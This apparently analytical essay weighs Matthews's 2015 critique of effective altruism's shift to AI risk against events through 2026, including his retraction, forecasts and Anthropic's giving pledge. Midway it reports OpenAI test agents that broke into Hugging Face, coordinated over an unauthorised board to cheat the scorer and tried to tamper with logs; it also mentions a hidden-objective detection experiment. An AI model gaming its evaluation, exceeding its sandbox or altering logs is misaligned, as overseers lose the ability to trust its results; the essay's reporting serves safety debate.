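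These posts are good evidence that influential people wanted to lead with poverty because it was easier to sell, but weaker evidence of a plan to deceive. They appeared on public forums, and the people writing them did not all agree. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2016 that he wasn't sure malaria nets should be the movement's public face. A 2019 guide for local organisers advised mentioning a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. Matthews had interviewed Bostrom about *Superintelligence* for Vox a year before the conference. Gleiberman, who also thinks the movement spoke differently to outsiders, calls the agenda "hidden in plain sight" and has no doubt that its members sincerely believe they are doing good.

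Weiss-Blatt makes the strongest claim, calling the public talk of giving to the poor a "mirage", but the money was real. GiveWell (2019), on a page updated in October 2026, says it has directed more than $3.5 billion and estimates that its grants through 2025 will avert over 430,000 deaths. A recruiter may have had mixed motives for praising bednets, but the bednets were still delivered. The posts don't show how many donors felt misled, or what those donors would have done had they known.

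### New money or diverted money?

Kaufman thought the complaint about diverted donations was mistaken. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism*, he argued that if people who gave to AI work had never heard of effective altruism, they would probably have spent the money on themselves, as most people do, so their gifts were mostly new giving. He accepted that some people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but he believed that people who joined the movement and gave dramatically more to poverty charities far outweighed them. Kaufman thought the AI advocates were wrong, so he wasn't defending his own choice of charity, but he offered no figures.

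Kaufman compared the movement with a world in which it didn't exist, where poverty charities would almost certainly have received less, whereas Matthews compared it with a movement that had stayed focused on poverty. By Matthews's standard, someone who joins to buy bednets and ends up funding MIRI is a loss to the poor, even if that person would have given nothing without the movement. The 2019 survey suggests that such shifts were common, but it measured priorities rather than donations, and a person can come to think AI matters most while still giving to GiveWell.

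Competition between causes is easier to see at a large funder with a fixed budget. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its letter that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", so its spending on AI safety can reduce what it spends on malaria. But it also says that nearly every one of its funds would have a higher budget in 2026, so for now its causes are competing over how fast each one grows. The AI boom could also bring in new donors for every cause, including staff of the AI company Anthropic, though *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) warns that whether and when that money will arrive is uncertain.

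### The charge of self-interest

None of this explains why people moved towards AI. A few months later, Wiblin, who had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered Matthews's remark about computer science majors in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been, if anything, harder to convince than people in related fields. Wiblin had been studying genetics and economics himself.

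Wiblin also thought the belief was too depressing to be wishful thinking. In the early days, most people who accepted it saw no clear solution and did not feel qualified to look for one, and many became despondent. Nearly everyone he knew who worried about AI had previously expected to do a lot of good on poverty or factory farming, so they had not needed AI to feel useful. The 2019 survey fits this, since most respondents who chose the long-term future had started with another cause. A commenter added that the well-paid work in computer science is in business, so a programmer looking for a flattering belief would do better to conclude that the best way to help is to earn a high salary and donate it.

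Wiblin's last argument was that the charge of self-interest would prove nothing even if it were accurate. If the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors, he argued, their having nothing to gain would not make the worry more persuasive to anyone. A critic who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant will not listen to anybody. He thought that physicists had probably been the first to see the danger of nuclear weapons, and that this was no reason to doubt them.

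This is right about dismissing a judgement outright, but a listener can give a judgement less weight without ignoring it. One commenter observed that researchers in every field tend to believe their field is very important, and that they all sound alike to outsiders. AI researchers' concern is therefore some evidence, but weaker evidence than Wiblin suggested.

Other commenters proposed narrower versions of Matthews's claim that survive most of these replies. One suggested replacing "computer science" with "math" or "math and philosophy". Another suggested that the bias lay in the choice of remedy. People with technical training might be right about the danger but too quick to favor technical research over alternatives such as political lobbying or changing how society approaches AI.

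GiveWell's August 2015 overview offers some support for this. GiveWell noted that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning work, roughly as one would expect if mathematicians and philosophers had founded the field. It also noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had paid little attention to governments using AI for weapons or social control, a danger it considered potentially as important as losing control of the machines. But the Future of Life Institute was already inviting proposals on law, economics and policy. The commenter who suggested the narrower version also granted that people often do best by working on what they know, and that this problem might need computer science more than most problems do.

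The surveys provide only limited evidence on this question. In 2019 men leaned more towards AI risk and women towards poverty, which is consistent with Matthews's view that a more varied movement would have chosen differently. By 2024 being a man made only a marginal difference to how respondents divided resources. In one of Rethink Priorities' 2019 analyses, people's priorities were more strongly associated with how active they were in the movement than with their field of study. That analysis accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in the answers, so motives that the surveys didn't ask about could explain much of the rest.

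## Matthews's 2026 retraction and what events since 2015 show

The charge of self-interest soon reached readers outside the movement. In September 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, relied on Matthews for its account of the Mountain View conference and repeated Bostrom's calculation, still without its factor of ten billion. She argued that people who use a method based on guesses can get exactly the answers they want, and she pointed to the technology investors who paid for research on existential risk: "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" Her larger objection was political. She thought effective altruists treated the symptoms of global inequality and left its causes alone. Still, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly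 halfway through the book.

Matthews grew closer to the movement. In 2018 he helped launch Future Perfect, a section of Vox that covers many of the problems effective altruists care about. In a 2022 essay he wrote that effective altruism had changed his life, mostly for the better, but that he was anxious about its turn to longtermism and its dependence on a few very rich donors. His anxiety about donors proved justified that November, when FTX collapsed.

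Other critics continued to make Matthews's original complaint. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) described longtermism as an outgrowth of a movement that had first concentrated on poverty and factory farming. The phrase "a rounding error" appeared again in April 2026, in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a 34th Street Magazine feature about students at the University of Pennsylvania. Brian Berkey, a professor there who gives the money he saves on travel and meals to GiveDirectly, used it to describe how global poverty looks to a longtermist. He agrees that existential risks deserve more attention than they once got, but he sees strong arguments for improving existing lives over creating new ones. That objection counters arguments based on astronomical numbers of future lives, but it doesn't affect the case for AI safety that counts only people alive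 today.

### What Matthews took back

Matthews published his retraction on the movement's forum on April 15, 2026. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong", because he had not taken remotely seriously a technology that did not yet exist. The people he met were all open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously, and he had dismissed it. He did not think he should have adopted a particular estimate of the danger in 2015, since those people disagreed about that and still do.

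He named three of them. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell was writing a philosophy PhD and is now responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's model. Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal and later founded Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety work. Matthews had thought they were making a bad career bet, but he says it "paid off more than I could have possibly imagined".

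These examples are good but unrepresentative. Matthews says he does not remember everyone he met that weekend, and the names people remember after eleven years tend to be those of people who became prominent. The careers of the people he names show that AI became important and that people who prepared early gained influence over it. The essay hardly discusses whether their influence made AI less dangerous.

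Matthews blamed his error on two habits of thought. The first was trust in mainstream institutions. He had assumed that if something so large were coming, computer scientists would have issued joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would have been preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or have less reason to try. The second was a dislike of anything that seemed like futurism. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that outsmarts people took too many leaps of imagination for someone who liked to think of himself as "a grumpy empiricist".

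Matthews's new rule is to give much more weight to the people who saw AI coming. He cites the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate and mostly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews put the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion, which would make a forecast that had seemed surprisingly bold at least a fifth too low. But these predictions concern spending and technical progress a year or two ahead, and nobody can have a comparable record on extinction. Matthews himself still views predictions of 30 percent annual economic growth with "extreme skepticism", though he would once have dismissed them outright.

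Matthews works in the Abundance and Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. One of the three people he thanked for comments on the draft, Claire Zabel, leads the funder's preparations for very rapid AI progress. A reader might discount his praise of the field a little for these reasons. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had made a similar admission in its annual letter a month earlier. He wrote that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted better than he had, and that he had at first doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent growth is also how bubbles form.

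The retraction is narrower than its tone suggests. Matthews did not address the probability argument or his complaint about the movement's demographics, and he did not say that money for AI safety had done more good than bednets.

### How the worries of 2015 have held up

A person can believe that AI will soon be powerful without believing that it will cause a catastrophe, and can believe both without believing that donating to AI safety is better than donating to the poor. Matthews's admission is strongest on AI's power. Berger's letter includes a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. That length rises from a few seconds for GPT-2 to around ten hours for models of early 2026. By then, METR was struggling to continue the measurement because the models could do most of its tasks.

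Forecasts made in 2026 spread more widely than the range of 2035 to 2050 that Carey had cited in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date, assuming such AI arrives this century, was 2050. The definitions differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but even the panel's later date is at the end of Carey's range. A reader who took the survey Carey cited at face value would have been better prepared than Matthews was, although one commenter in 2015 dismissed such surveys because past predictions of human-level AI had been wildly inaccurate.

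Evidence of danger is harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a general method of cheating on the test. They then cooperated for days to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt works at Redwood, and Cotra was one of two METR staff who investigated with him. They had six days in total at OpenAI, according to the summary that beSpacific (2026) republished.

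By the investigators' account, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The episode is a small, real example of the point behind Bostrom's paperclip story, because capable systems pursuing a modest goal broke into someone else's computers. It fell far short of a catastrophe, but Matthews's suggestion that AI might remain a mere tool is now much harder to defend.

Anthropic's models had caused nothing so dramatic, and the company argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently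 ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as they improve.

According to 34th Street Magazine's account of a 2025 paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, even a group of sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI by 2100. That outcome could be either the death of more than half of humanity or a collapse in average happiness, which could happen without any deaths, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

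A higher estimate of the danger changes the comparison with poverty work. If only living people count, $1 billion of safety work has to reduce the risk by 0.0025 percentage points to match poverty work. That is one-fortieth of the 0.1 percent risk that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, but only one four-hundredth of a 1 percent risk. The events of the past decade have therefore plausibly lowered the share of the risk that safety work has to remove, but they have not shown that it removes that much. If the work makes AI more dangerous, the size of the risk is not a reason to fund it.

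In his list of Coefficient Giving's successes, Berger reports more than 100,000 lives saved through global health work, but he gives no comparable figure for AI safety and instead describes researchers and institutions. One is MATS, a training programme that received $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These are real results, but nobody knows how much they reduce risk, and Berger says Coefficient Giving has no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well".

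### Has safety work changed the outcome?

One forum reader accepted that Matthews had been wrong about AI progress and called this "a huge update", but still thought scepticism about the movement's shift to AI had been fair. The reader argued that people had known about dangerous machines since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, so governments and churches might have started worrying without effective altruists. The reader added that AI companies had commercial reasons to study their models, because customers do not want a black box. The reader could not name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood, and suspected that Askell's work on Claude's character might amount to a brittle mask.

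Another reader answered with an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The sceptic called the set-up artificial, comparing it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. That may be too harsh, since finding a planted flaw is a sensible early test of a detection tool. But the experiment cannot show whether the tool would have existed without the safety movement, which was half of the sceptic's question.

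A third participant argued more broadly that effective altruists had helped to staff government AI safety institutes, build independent evaluators such as METR and train new researchers, often by accepting lower pay. Although some of this would have happened eventually, the participant thought that having it earlier was still worth something. Another reader pointed out that these are all steps towards a safer outcome, whereas the sceptic had asked about the outcome itself. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is reasonable, but it also means that the strongest evidence for safety spending is still to come, as it was in 2015.

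The exchange also produced an argument against bednets, which is that the risk of extinction makes them less valuable because estimates of their value assume that the children they save will live full lives and earn more as adults. But a 10 percent chance of early extinction reduces the expected benefit of a net by about 10 percent, which is small compared with the disagreement over what a safety donation achieves, where estimates differ by several powers of ten.

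### Did the people who feared AI help to build it?

The blogger henryaj made a more damaging criticism in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models that merely continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. Then a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it gets larger. Those predictions made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run.

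Amodei pressed hardest, according to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips to OpenAI, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for the next language model, despite many colleagues' doubts. He later left and co-founded Anthropic, which built its own frontier models. James Ball (2025) reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky had earlier helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

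Matthews had anticipated this problem in 2015, when he wrote that it was hard to think of ways to tackle AI risk other than more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over". Carey replied that the field also worked on politics, strategy and forecasting, and that its main aim had long been to make safety technology advance faster than raw intelligence. He cited a recent talk in which Russell had recommended more work on systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be odd if every one of these approaches increased the danger.

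Training from human feedback infers what people want in order to fine-tune a deep neural network, so it combines the two things Russell wanted to separate. Carey was right that some safety work could be harmless, but one very successful technique that speeds up the whole industry may matter more than many harmless papers. Matthews's warning has held up better than almost anything else in his article, yet he does not mention it in his retraction, and even counts the co-founding of Anthropic among the achievements of the people he had underrated.

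Developing AI faster can reduce other extinction risks even if it raises the risk from AI itself. In September 2015 GiveWell published a model which assumed that safe advanced AI would make other extinction risks negligible, so that getting it sooner would leave less time for a pandemic or a war to wipe out humanity. GiveWell used the model to calculate how much extra AI risk would cancel that benefit. To illustrate with our own round numbers, suppose the other risks total 8.5 percent, spread evenly over 85 years. Getting safe AI a year earlier then removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If AI's own risk is 5 percent, hurrying does net harm if it raises that risk above about 5.1 percent. Anyone who expects another year of safety research to reduce AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points should therefore prefer AI to arrive later.

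Anthropic's founders presumably hoped to be a safer competitor, but the company has not slowed down. It was developing AI twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow the growth of model capabilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

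For these reasons, one forum reader thought early AI safety efforts might have done more harm than good, but noted that this would not count against safety work now. If the race has already started, a donor today can only affect how it goes.

### The billions that Anthropic's founders have promised

Another reply to the sceptics was that the movement's turn to AI might pay for bednets. Many of Anthropic's founders and early employees had close ties to effective altruism, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares. James Pollard (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that two of them, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, bonded as graduate students over which charitable causes could do the most good. Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of the movement, told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime"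 opportunity to make an impact on extreme poverty.

The value of the founders' pledge has grown quickly. In the forum discussion of Matthews's essay, a reader put it at $37.8 billion. In October Tatiana Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' combined stock at about $99 billion, which made the 80 percent pledge worth $79 billion. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Pollard valued the pledge at $112 billion, based on the offer price. The October and November figures are consistent with a rise in the share price. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports holdings of about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all, which implies a price of about $59 a share in October and $83 at the offering. The pledge's value therefore rose by two-fifths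 in a month without the founders promising anything more, and it could fall just as fast.

The pledged money may also never arrive. As Nicole Canelakes emphasises in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), the company describes the pledge in those words in its own filing. Many employees may become large donors too, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard found that nobody yet knows which causes the new donors will choose. Given the founders' views on AI, a good part of the money will probably go to AI safety.

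But even a small share of the money would help the poor enormously. If a tenth of the $112 billion goes to charities like GiveWell's, and the cost of saving a life doubles to $10,000 as the cheapest opportunities run out, the money would save about 1.1 million people, roughly eleven times as many as Coefficient Giving's health grants have saved so far. Nobody Matthews quoted in 2015 had defended AI work on these grounds, so the gain would be a lucky by-product of their reasoning, but it would be just as valuable.

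Henryaj's objection also applies here, because the company that made the founders rich may have made AI more dangerous. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, an increase in extinction risk of 0.014 percentage points, or about one in 7,000, would cause as many expected deaths as that tenth of the pledge would prevent. An equal decrease would double the benefit. None of the reviews of Anthropic's models is anywhere near that precise.
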